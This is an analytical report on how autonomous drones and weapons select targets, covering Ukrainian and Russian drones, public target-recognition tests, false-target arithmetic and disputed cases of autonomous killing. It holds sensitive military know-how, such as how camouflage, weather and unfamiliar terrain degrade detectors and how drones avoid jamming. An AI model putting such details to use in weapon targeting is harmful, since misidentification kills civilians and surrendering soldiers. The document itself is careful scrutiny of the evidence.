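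Long-range drones can fly much of their route autonomously without choosing their targets. The drones Ukraine uses for strikes deep inside Russia follow routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints, and some navigate by comparing camera images with stored maps. People select the refinery or airfield in advance. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that has attacked Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that he usually receives a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages and that the final approach is mainly manual.

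### Does terminal guidance hit more often?

According to the 2025 CSIS study, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The figures come from interviews, and people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct. However, some of those people sell the technology, and the study gives no count of recorded flights.

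CSIS summarises the gain as "three to four times", which is right only for pilots at the top of the earlier range of 10 to 20 per cent. Rising from 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 is an improvement of 3.5 to 4 times. Pilots who started at 10 per cent would improve by a factor of seven or eight. Highly skilled pilots, who typically succeed in 30 to 50 per cent of missions by hand, would improve by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.7. The software helps weak pilots most, so the average gain depends on how skilled the pilots were.

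Other published figures are similar but add little independent support. Kirichenko (2025), in the US Army War College's online journal, reports an increase from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. When announcing mass production of his company's module, Azhnyuk said it had made strikes two to four times as effective in the brigades using it (Litnarovych, *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning*).

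Better evidence came in September 2026, when Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1, the state's defence-technology cluster, tested seven makers' systems in the same scenario. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. To pass, a team needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven succeeded.

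These results are encouraging for the makers but don't establish a hit rate. A drone that hits half the time has an even chance of hitting at least twice in three attempts. If all seven systems had that hit rate, six or more would pass about 6 per cent of the time. If they hit 70 per cent of the time, the chance would be slightly better than even. The results therefore fit the figures from the interviews, but they come from a test range. The ministry's account mentions no jamming, decoys or civilian traffic. It also doesn't say who confirmed that the vehicle was the right one, or whether there were other vehicles the software could have chosen.

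The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the beginning of 2026. This is an increase in the number of hits, so the army could have achieved it by flying ten times as many guided drones with the same success rate.

None of these figures measures whether the target was the right one. Suppose that pilots send out 100 drones and mark the wrong vehicle one time in ten. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, the drones hit about 15 vehicles, of which one or two are wrong. At 75 per cent, they hit 75, of which seven or eight are wrong. Terminal guidance makes each mistake much more likely to end in a hit, even if the pilots' judgement is no worse, though the army may need fewer drones for the same result. It may also bring in pilots with less practice at identifying targets. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a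 day, which is probably too little time to learn to tell a military lorry from a borrowed or civilian one in a blurred picture.

### How common is each level of autonomy?

In 2024 Ukraine built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 with AI features, about one for every 200 built. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukrainian output of FPV drones at 4.5 million a year by 2025, but nobody has published the share that carried terminal guidance.

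Manual piloting was probably still the most common method in autumn 2026. The ministry said in September that autonomous guidance was already in use but "needs to be scaled up", and it had only just held its first large test of competing systems. Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, but this count does not measure how many drones of each model they fly.

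The claimed tenfold increase does not show how common guided strikes are either, because the ministry gave no starting figure. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, reported 39,200 hits by one-way attack drones in September 2025, according to Hromadske's *Ukrainian drones hit 66,500 Russian targets in September, up 10.8% from August* (2025). A tenfold increase from 100 guided strikes a month to 1,000 would equal less than 3 per cent of that total, while one from 3,000 to 30,000 would equal about three-quarters.

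Terminal guidance has also spread to interceptors, the drones that ram or blow up the Shahed attack drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that an interceptor had shot down a Shahed with 95 per cent of the engagement automated, from launch to destruction. The headline of the ministry's *Next-generation interceptors* describes such drones as working "autonomously", while Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) emphasises that an operator still had to click once. The percentage is of little use for judging human control, because if that click approves the target, the operator still makes the whole decision. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) describes interceptors that work this way, flying to the Shahed by themselves once an operator has locked on to it.

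There is less evidence that drones choose their own targets, and the accounts conflict. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose targets when Russian jamming cuts off direct control. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza as ones that humans still control remotely. Part of the conflict may come from the difference between what a drone can do and how a unit uses it. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have described the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat that can work with or without a pilot. An army could own many such drones and still have a person mark nearly every target.

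NPR's description is harder to reconcile with what is known about Russia's V2U. In March 2025, Bondar found that full autonomy was not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine. In April 2026, she judged in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia had likely fielded a fully autonomous system. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2U drones found a computer able to run recognition software, but no communication components that would let an operator control them. This physical evidence is more reliable than a sales brochure, although it comes from Russia's enemy. Ukrainian analysts drew a similar conclusion from the wreckage of a Russian Molniya that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

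Russia's Lancet is a loitering munition that pilots originally steered. Two US officials said Russia was also building versions that can circle and pick targets autonomously, according to a New York Times report carried by the Indian Express as *Mutually automated destruction* (2026). The report does not give the number of such Lancets. Russia has reportedly put AI on some Shahed drones as well (Bondar, *Inside Russia's plan to build autonomous drone swarms*), though the software on board may only navigate.

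By late 2026, drones that steer themselves on the final approach to a target chosen by a human were established in Ukraine. Their use was growing fast, though nobody outside the armed forces knows from what starting level. Drones that choose their own targets very probably existed on the Russian side and were at least available on the Ukrainian side. No public source shows that they accounted for more than a small part of either army's strikes.

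### Fibre-optic control

Jamming is the most common argument for giving drones more autonomy, but fibre-optic drones defeat radio jamming while keeping the pilot connected. Each carries a spool of very thin glass fibre, which unwinds behind it as it flies. The fibre carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone as pulses of light. Radio jammers have no effect on this link, and hills and buildings do not block it as they block a radio signal. The pilot can usually see a clear picture until impact.

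In the strike on the lorry, a fibre-optic cable would let the pilot call off the attack despite jamming. If the pilot saw the lorry turn into the village, they could steer the drone into a field. The drone would not need software to recognise or track the lorry.

The fibre spool, however, takes up weight that could go to explosives or batteries, its length limits the drone's range, and the fibre can snag or break. Each drone also needs a pilot's full attention for the whole flight. That is a serious drawback for Ukraine, whose forces told CSIS that they want to replace people in combat because Russia has so many more of them. Fibre therefore weakens the claim that jamming makes autonomy necessary, at least for short flights with a trained pilot. Long distances and a shortage of pilots remain arguments for autonomy.

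An operator who stays connected to the drone may still choose targets unlawfully. Ukrainian civilians have described drones "hunting" them as they shop or go to school, and WGCU reports that humans were in control in these cases.

### Coordinated groups of drones

CSIS uses the word "swarm" only for drones that communicate, make decisions and adapt together, which is much harder than flying many at once. People often use it for any large number of drones. At an air show in Zhuhai in 2016, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in formation, but they were shown destroying a missile launcher only in a separate animated film.

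As of early 2025, Ukraine had carried out small experiments with drone swarms but had not fielded a true one. The V2U appears to be the closest thing to a swarm in combat. Its drones have reportedly used visual markings to coordinate their flight, so they do not need a radio link with one another. CSIS calls this "swarm-like", which is sensibly cautious because drones can keep each other in view without dividing targets among themselves. China is developing systems in which dozens of drones would coordinate attacks without human input, according to US officials quoted by The Indian Express, but the officials gave no test results.

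Who authorises such a group's attacks depends on what the operator approves. An operator might see five armoured vehicles in a column, mark all five and release five drones. If the software only decides which drone attacks which vehicle, the group is semi-autonomous under the US definition. If one drone then finds a sixth vehicle behind a barn and attacks it, the group has acted as an autonomous weapon, because the operator did not select that target. One approval can therefore cover a single attack, a fixed list of attacks or attacks on whatever the drones find. If the V2U really has no link to an operator, nobody authorises its individual attacks after launch.

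### Armed ground robots

In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry. Some of the vehicles carried machine guns, and others cleared mines. The force destroyed the positions, and the surviving machines returned. This was the first fully uncrewed operation by Ukrainian forces. Soldiers away from the danger still made all the decisions, and CSIS points out that the operation was not autonomous because people drove and fired the machines by remote control.

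Software has begun to help with aiming. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes remotely controlled machine guns from the Ukrainian company DevDroid that can use AI to track targets. Driving is harder to automate, and CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to apply autonomous navigation to ground vehicles, which are more complex and costly to automate than small aircraft. Russia has had trouble with remote control as well. An uncrewed armed vehicle it was testing in Syria by 2018 lost its signal and missed targets.

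The American company Foundation is building a humanlike robot, the Phantom, and in May 2026 released footage of it loading a mortar, a task that does not involve choosing where the shell lands. The company says it has tested its robots in Ukraine, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon*. Its founder, Sankaet Pathak, has said he would reduce human involvement when a robot has less than a minute to act and could save lives. The same lack of time justifies the Phalanx, but the Phantom would operate among people.

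### Uncrewed combat aircraft

Larger aircraft can already fly difficult missions with little help. In 2024 Ukrainian forces launched a V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone made by the American company Shield AI, from about 40 kilometres behind the front. Its software could estimate its position without satellite signals. The drone flew a further 95 kilometres into contested territory, found a battery of Russian anti-aircraft missiles and sent back the coordinates. A HIMARS rocket launcher then struck the battery. CSIS based this account on discussions with the manufacturer. The V-BAT was unarmed on this mission, and people elsewhere made the decision to fire.

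In March 2026, the American company Anduril began producing Fury, a self-flying jet meant for combat, at a factory in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. American officials had urged companies to move faster after a September 2025 parade in Beijing, where China displayed drones meant to fly autonomously beside crewed fighters. Neither the start of production nor the parade shows how well these aircraft would perform in combat.

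The term "self-flying" also leaves open who would authorise Fury to fire. The pilot of a crewed fighter nearby could approve each missile seconds before launch, or a commander could permit Fury an hour earlier, before take-off, to attack any aircraft of certain types inside a certain area. The American standard of appropriate human judgment could allow either. Michael Horowitz, a defence official in the Biden administration, told The Spokesman-Review that with more advanced autonomous weapons "the last point of human responsibility changes, but human responsibility never goes away", at least under Pentagon policy.

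## How reliably do these weapons recognise the right target?

A commander who lets a drone attack any tank in an area relies on its software to tell a tank from a tractor. Hit rates are a poor measure of this ability, because a drone can hit the wrong vehicle precisely. Whether the software identifies a target correctly depends on what the sensor picks up, what the target profile contains and what else is in the area.

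### Matching a signal and matching a picture

The receiver of a radar-seeking munition like the Harpy measures a few properties of each radio signal, such as its frequency, the length of its pulses and the interval between them. A signal matches the target profile if these values fall within the limits set for a listed radar model.

Recognising a radar by its signal is fairly easy. The signal is much the same by day, at night or under a camouflage net, and few civilian objects transmit like a radar that guides missiles. But a match identifies only the model of transmitter. Russia and Ukraine both inherited Soviet air-defence radars, so a match with one of those models would not show whose radar it was.

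A camera image of a tank is a grid of numbers, and nearly all of them change when the tank turns, the light changes or the drone comes closer. Nobody could write down the values that mean "tank", so developers train a neural network on pictures that people have labelled. The target profile ends up spread across the network's internal settings, where nobody can read it directly. Given a new image, the network draws boxes around objects and gives each a label and a score. The software treats an object as a target if its score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more of the tanks but also flags more tractors.

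*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a study of software that detects drones using heat-sensing cameras, measures two kinds of mistake separately. The *false negative rate* is the share of real targets that the software misses. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged objects that are not targets. Both kinds of mistake matter to commanders, and the second also matters to civilians living nearby.

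Some aircraft and missiles build a picture from radar echoes. Recognising a target in such a picture is more like recognising one in a camera image than detecting a radar's signal, as the Harpy does. The software has to locate possible targets and then classify them. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), it must also cope with grainy images, vehicles in unusual positions, obstructions and jamming.

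### What the public tests found

Most of the recent public tests come from TNO, a Dutch research institute that works for the armed forces, and its partners. These tests used general-purpose software, sometimes with extra training, rather than the software inside a weapon, so the results are a better guide to what makes recognition difficult than to how often a particular drone misidentifies a target.

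The broadest test is by Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. They ran eight families of detection software on 3,316 frames from 80 videos filmed at military sites in France and Norway. The footage was unpublished, so none of the software could have learned from it. The software had to find people and vehicles, some small or partly hidden by trees. The best detector scored 29 per cent in *average precision*, which combines the share of real objects found with the share of detections that are correct. On small objects filmed from the air, no detector exceeded 10 per cent on a stricter version of the measure, which requires the box a detector draws around an object to fit more closely. On large images of people, every detector scored at least 58 per cent on this stricter measure without extra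 training.

These scores are not the share of objects that the software recognised. They probably understate what a military developer could achieve, because none of the detectors had been trained on military vehicles. Some also lost marks for finding a tank but leaving its gun barrel outside the box, which would hardly matter in a war. But the test was lenient in counting civilian and military vehicles as one class, so a detector that labelled a tank as a bus lost no marks.

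Vehicles are harder to recognise from further away, because one three times as distant covers a ninth as many pixels. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) tested how well general AI models could name eight types of vehicle in photographs taken from one to five kilometres away. When reasoning step by step, the best model, GPT-4o, was right 68 to 74 per cent of the time at one and two kilometres, but 34 to 36 per cent at three to five. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would presumably score higher. However, no model can recover detail that the camera never recorded, so at long range a better lens or a closer approach may help more than better software.

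*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (TNO's van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested image-recognition models on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle, partly covered with grey specks to imitate snow, streaks to imitate rain, or solid bars. One model identified 81 per cent of the clear pictures correctly. When about 80 per cent of the picture was covered, its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points with bars and by 60 with rain streaks. Bars leave whole parts of the vehicle visible, such as a turret or a set of wheels, whereas streaks break up every part.

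The same study found that extra training can greatly improve a model's accuracy in clear weather but barely improve it in snow, so a buyer who sees only the clear-weather score can be misled. A light form of training on the 18 types raised another model's accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent. Its robustness to snow, which is its average accuracy across all amounts of snow divided by its accuracy on clear pictures, fell from 54 to 36 per cent. Multiplying robustness by accuracy on clear pictures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 per cent before the training and 32 per cent after it.

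**Camouflage.** *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained to recognise 15 types of military vehicle from 360 photographs without camouflage. Its average precision was 86.6 per cent on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 per cent on 303 real photographs of camouflaged ones. Precision was lowest, at 54.1 per cent, for vehicles disguised with branches and leaves. Most of the photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The types included the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, which Ukraine uses. An army whose software confused the two could attack its own side, although it is not clear from the scores which types the detector mixed up.

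Stein and colleagues then used an AI image editor to add camouflage to the training photographs, which raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 per cent. The score improved for foliage and netting but not for multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor and which the editor could not imitate well. Training can therefore recover much of the loss, but mainly for disguises that developers have foreseen and can reproduce.

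**Unfamiliar terrain.** Roads, buildings, light and common types of vehicle differ between regions, and software can come to depend on those in the region where it was trained. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors trained on aerial pictures of one region did poorly in another. The pictures included new collections from New Zealand and Utah. Adding artificial pictures in the style of the new region to the training improved the detectors' scores by 4 to 23 per cent, but making them required real photographs of that region in advance. An army may have such photographs of a front it has watched for years but may lack them for a town it has just reached.

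Software that looks for landmines has the same weakness. In *SULAND v2* (2026), every detector lost accuracy on unfamiliar scenes, though some lost far less than others. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a 2026 review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, reports that even large models with very broad training perform worse under new conditions. It describes the problem as especially serious for armed forces, because large, representative collections of military pictures are expensive or impossible to obtain.

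Footage from a war produced the most uneven results. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) took 289 pictures of military vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine and had one model sort them into types such as lorries, personnel carriers and self-propelled guns. It was right 81 per cent of the time on the first video, 45 per cent on the second and 88 per cent on the third. The study links these differences to video quality. Anyone who had tested the model only on the first and third videos would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the second.

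### How a small error rate produces many wrong targets

Even software with excellent scores can choose the wrong target about half the time if real targets are rare. The following figures are an illustration, not a test result. Suppose an area contains 10 tanks and 500 civilian vehicles. The software detects 95 per cent of the tanks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles. On average it marks 9.5 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles:

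false discovery rate = 10 ÷ (10 + 9.5) ≈ 51 per cent

About half of the vehicles the software targets are civilian, although it classifies 98 per cent of civilian vehicles correctly. The software is the same in every row of the table below, and only the amount of civilian traffic changes.

| Civilian vehicles in the area | Tanks marked (of 10) | Civilian vehicles marked | Share of marked targets that are wrong |
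|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 9.5 | 1 | about 10% |
| 500 | 9.5 | 10 | about 51% |
| 5,000 | 9.5 | 100 | about 91% |

Limits on where a weapon may search can matter more than better software. If the software wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian vehicles, moving the attack from an area with 500 of them to one with 50 cuts the number of wrong targets from ten to one. To get the same result in the original area, developers would have to reduce the rate of false flags to 0.2 per cent. To bring the share of wrong targets down to 5 per cent there, they would need a rate of about 0.1 per cent, or one civilian vehicle in 1,000. They could lower the rate by raising the threshold for flagging a target, but the software would then miss more tanks. A person could remove many of the errors by properly checking every flagged object.

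The illustration leaves out that a real detector makes more mistakes on some vehicles than on others. It might almost never mistake a small red hatchback for a military vehicle but mistake a tracked excavator for one every time, so its error rate depends on which vehicles are on the road. The public tests are little help in estimating that rate. Most of TNO's tests used only military vehicles, and the study that included civilian ones merged the two groups. Ranasinghe and colleagues used some computer-generated desert scenes with both kinds, but reported overall accuracy, not how often the software mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one.

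### Recognising a soldier who may not be attacked

Even when software correctly identifies an object as a tank, attacking it may be unlawful, because the crew may be climbing out to surrender. Judging whether an attack is lawful is even harder when the target is a person, because the law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A uniform and a rifle help to identify a soldier, but a badly wounded soldier may still have both.

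Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, doubts that autonomous weapons can tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender, according to WGCU. She argues that misidentification is very likely because the technology does not understand context as a person does. This is her expert judgement of current technology, not a test result.

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) explains why it is so hard for a weapon to recognise people protected by law. A medic may wear a red cross, but most protected people carry no emblem. A weapon would have to infer their status from injuries, posture and surroundings, often in drone video. It would also have to distinguish a wounded soldier from one lying in ambush, who remains a lawful target, even though both may lie motionless and look alike from above.

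*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) is more hopeful. It describes recognising protective symbols, basic signs of surrender and perhaps soldiers who are out of action as ranging from easy to difficult, "but not impossible". Its example is standard software that finds the red crosses on the tents and lorries of a mobile hospital. This is useful, but it is at the easy end of the range because a red cross has a fixed shape.

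Soldiers can signal surrender in many ways. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a weapon that holds its fire when it detects a white flag would still lack a person's ability to adapt to the circumstances. A soldier without a flag might wave a bandage, kneel or walk slowly towards a drone with empty hands. A human observer could work out that each of these meant surrender without having seen it before.

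Their assessment dates from 2020, before AI models could describe a scene in words and give reasons for a conclusion. Such models may narrow the gap, but they can give plausible reasons for wrong answers. In tests by Ranasinghe and colleagues, GPT-4o labelled a tank in heavy simulated rain as a boat. Its stated reason was that the curved hull and surrounding water indicated a vehicle built for navigation. A current model might well identify the tank correctly, but that would not show that it could recognise surrender.

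Testing whether software can recognise surrender would require many recordings in which it is known whether the person was surrendering. Developers can check whether a photograph shows a T-90 tank, but they often cannot find out whether a man filmed in a ditch was wounded, hiding or about to give up, particularly if the drone then killed him. Actors could stage such scenes, but software that recognised the actors might not recognise frightened people in smoke.

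The danger of a mistake also depends on what the software is for. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that reports wounded soldiers to an operator and advises that there is no valid target. If the assistant overlooked a wounded man, the operator might still notice him, whereas an autonomous weapon that overlooked him would go ahead with the attack.

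### People make mistakes too

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that human soldiers also misidentify targets, especially when frightened or exhausted. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, is critical of these weapons but reports the argument that removing stress from combat decisions could prevent atrocities.

Human error is a serious problem. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) cites an analysis in which the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, studied more than 2,000 real incidents of civilian harm and sorted the causes into twelve pathways, some involving misidentification and others collateral damage. One proposed remedy is software that compares earlier pictures of a place with new ones taken shortly before an attack and warns if someone may have entered the area.

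This evidence supports giving people better information more directly than it supports letting a weapon choose its target. It also does not show how often people are wrong, because the analysis covered incidents in which civilians were harmed. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how often soldiers identified the target correctly and how often they rightly held their fire.

To find out whether software is better than soldiers at recognising targets, researchers would have to give experienced soldiers and the software the same footage and the same time to decide. The scenes would need a realistic proportion of civilians, as well as people who were wounded or surrendering, and an independent record of who everyone was. Researchers would count both wrong attacks and missed targets, since software that never attacked would make no wrong attacks. Another group of soldiers should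 use the software, because they might do better than either alone.

The TNO tests and the American test of vehicles at long range compared software's answers with correct labels, not with the answers of soldiers looking at the same pictures. An armed force may have made the comparison with soldiers and not published the result. The public test results don't show whether software or soldiers recognise targets more reliably, and the answer could differ between tanks in a desert and people in a town.

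### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Alblas and colleagues explain that engineers can work through the possible failures of a weapon that follows fixed rules, but not those of a weapon that relies on image recognition. A trained network contains no readable rule for what counts as a tank, and the number of possible pictures is practically unlimited. If the army bought the network from a company, it may not know which pictures the network was trained on. Testers can only try a sample of pictures and hope that it resembles what the weapon will encounter in use.

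Rare errors take a large sample to measure. An army would have to test its software on about 3,000 civilian vehicles, without a single false flag, to be 95 per cent confident that the software flags fewer than one in 1,000, roughly the rate that the illustration required. Successive frames of one car would not count as separate cases. Liezenga and colleagues had more than 3,000 frames, but from only 80 videos at two sites. Each company in Ukraine's September trial had at most three attempts.

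Enemies also change their tactics in response to a weapon. Boulanin and colleagues warned that an intelligent adversary could easily trick autonomous systems, and that these systems cannot adapt to situations their programmers did not foresee. A test can include existing camouflage and decoys, but not those the enemy will invent after seeing the weapon in action. A weapon's success may therefore make its test results out of date by prompting the enemy to adapt.

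Developers respond with updates, but an update can make the software worse at something it used to do well. When Liezenga and colleagues gave their best detector extra training on civilian drone footage, its average precision rose from 18.7 to 25.8 per cent on pictures taken from the air but fell from 29.7 to 21.9 per cent on pictures taken from the ground. An army that tested it only on aerial pictures would have missed the decline. In principle, each new version needs the full set of tests again, which is hard to do during a war when companies constantly revise their software.

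Software that keeps learning during operations can also change after lawyers and engineers have examined it. States must carry out a legal review before using a new weapon, and GIGA argues that such changes make this review meaningless. The argument does not apply to software that stops learning before deployment, because reviewers can examine the version soldiers will use.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge how reliable these weapons are. The French and Norwegian footage is available only to the project's partners, which kept it out of the software's training but also prevents other researchers from repeating the test. Armed forces have good reason to hide their weapons' errors, which an enemy could exploit, and manufacturers have a commercial reason to hide them. GIGA states that autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants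 in complex urban surroundings, but it gives no test results for those weapons. Without such results, outsiders cannot verify that claim or a manufacturer's assurance that its drone can make the distinction reliably.

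## Have autonomous weapons already killed people no human had chosen?

In November 2026, states met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. News reports from that week disagreed on whether anyone had used such a weapon yet. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reported that experts cited by the German news agency DPA saw no evidence that fully autonomous lethal weapons were in use. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa worded the statement as no evidence of their use in armed conflicts. Days later, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quoted activists who said that drones able to strike targets independently had "already been deployed in some select instances", though not widely.

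The two statements can both be true, because an army can deploy such a drone without letting it choose targets. But the reports don't name the experts or the instances, so readers have to look at the known cases. For each case, it helps to ask whether the weapon could choose its own target, whether that mode was on, whether anyone died, and who says so.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small attack drone with rotors, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. In 2020 Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish help, drove the forces of General Khalifa Haftar back from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates breaches of the arms embargo, wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or" by lethal autonomous weapons, and it named the Kargu-2 as an example alongside other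 loitering munitions. It added that users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

This wording leaves the main question open. The "or" means that the Panel did not attribute any particular attack to a Kargu-2. It described how users had programmed the weapons, but not what any one of them did. It also did not attribute any deaths to them. The "significant casualties" mentioned in its next paragraph were suffered by Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. An NPR report carried by WRVO (2021) pointed out that the Panel had not explicitly said the autonomous weapons killed anyone. Yet George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) said that, according to the UN, the Kargu-2 had contributed to casualties.

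The Panel's sources are hard to check. It cited confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, think-tank papers, its own analysis and comments on social media for its account of the fighting. Its main concern was who had shipped which weapons to Libya, and it was definite that Turkey had violated the embargo with the Kargu-2.

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacks autonomously. He said that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack until it happens, according to EurAsian Times. Ismail Demir, then Turkey's senior defence procurement official, also rejected the allegation, saying that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for the final order (TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*). However, STM had advertised an autonomous attack capability. The drone could have had this capability without anyone using it. In that case, Güleryüz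 was describing how operators use the drone, and a user in Libya could have used it differently.

Zachary Kallenborn, a George Mason University researcher who helped bring the passage to public attention, made the same distinction. He said the weapon can attack people autonomously, but nobody knows whether it did. In his view, the only real question is whether an operator decided to use that mode against humans.

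### Nagorno-Karabakh and the Saker Scout

The evidence from the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia is even weaker. *Was artificial intelligence drone deployed to kill in Libya*, in The Observer (Uganda), mentions only rumours that Azerbaijani forces used Turkish-supplied AI drones alongside remotely guided ones.

Azerbaijan also had the Israeli Harop, which can work with or without an operator. Footage of a Harop killing the crew of a radar vehicle would not show which mode it was in. It is plausible that some Azerbaijani munition chose its own target in 2020, but the rumours about Turkish drones are not evidence that one did.

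The Saker Scout is a Ukrainian quadcopter with software that can reportedly recognise 64 types of Russian military target, even under camouflage. *The Robot-Human War Has Just Begun*, an article in the opinion newsletter andmagazine, repeats reports from 2023 that the drone was hunting and destroying crewed Russian vehicles autonomously. It then calls the Saker Scout an early example of "semi-autonomous or fully autonomous" drones in combat, which leaves unclear whether a human chose the targets. The article gives no date, place or witness for any such attack. The software may well be able to recognise those targets, but that is not evidence that it chose one and killed someone.

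### Ukraine's "Terminator mode"

A more specific claim appeared in June 2026. *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (New Scientist, 2026) reports that a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told the magazine about a test two years earlier involving drones set to destroy anything in a given area. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware) identifies him as Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

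Kokhanovskyy said that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front line and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets and attacked them. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video, so people learned the results only by sending piloted drones to look at the area afterwards. He said that the drones had killed Russian soldiers, that this was a test, and that Ukraine never used the method more widely.

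If he is right, this is the clearest case of software selecting and killing people. He is a named source who described how the drones worked and how observers checked the outcome. He also volunteered a detail that is awkward for his country, because a weapon that kills everything it detects in an area doesn't distinguish between fighting and wounded soldiers. But he sells drones and was speaking to journalists, and his words "we know everything will be dead" sound more like a sales pitch than a description of a trial with ten aircraft.

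Accounts of his role also differ. According to andmagazine, he supplied the technology, whereas PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* reports that his present company, Aero Center, took no part, although he claims first-hand knowledge. Both could be true if he worked on the test before joining Aero Center or outside it. Small Wars Journal treats the report as unconfirmed. The piloted drones that inspected the area could presumably have filmed bodies, but artillery and ordinary drones kill people on that front every day, so footage alone would not show what had killed them.

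### Russia's V2U and the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Captured examples of Russia's V2U drone reportedly had no equipment for an operator to control them. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence has also said the V2U's computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, lets it select targets and fly by itself.

The parts listed in that account include an Intel wireless adapter. Adapters of this kind normally work over short distances, so it could not replace a pilot's radio, and its presence is consistent with the absence of a control link. The powerful computer is weaker evidence that the V2U chooses its own targets than it appears, because the drone also uses it to navigate by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence has found the same type of module in a Russian cruise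 missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), nobody had publicly reported any deaths from Russian drones that choose their own targets before July 2026.

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small Russian attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the reasons why Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe that no human was steering:

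- The drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.
- The drones contained Jetson Orin computers.
- The computer from the Zaporizhzhia strike was not encrypted. Experts found terrain images on it and code that, they said, showed which kinds of target the software had learned to recognise and attack.

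The missing antennas and radio silence suggest that no pilot was controlling the drone by radio. A fibre-optic drone would also have a camera and no antenna, but it would normally leave a spool of glass fibre, and neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions one. The terrain images are consistent with a drone that only flies to a place chosen in advance. Only the recognition code supports the further claim that the drone could choose its target on arrival, and so far the public cannot check the Ukrainian experts' reading of that code.

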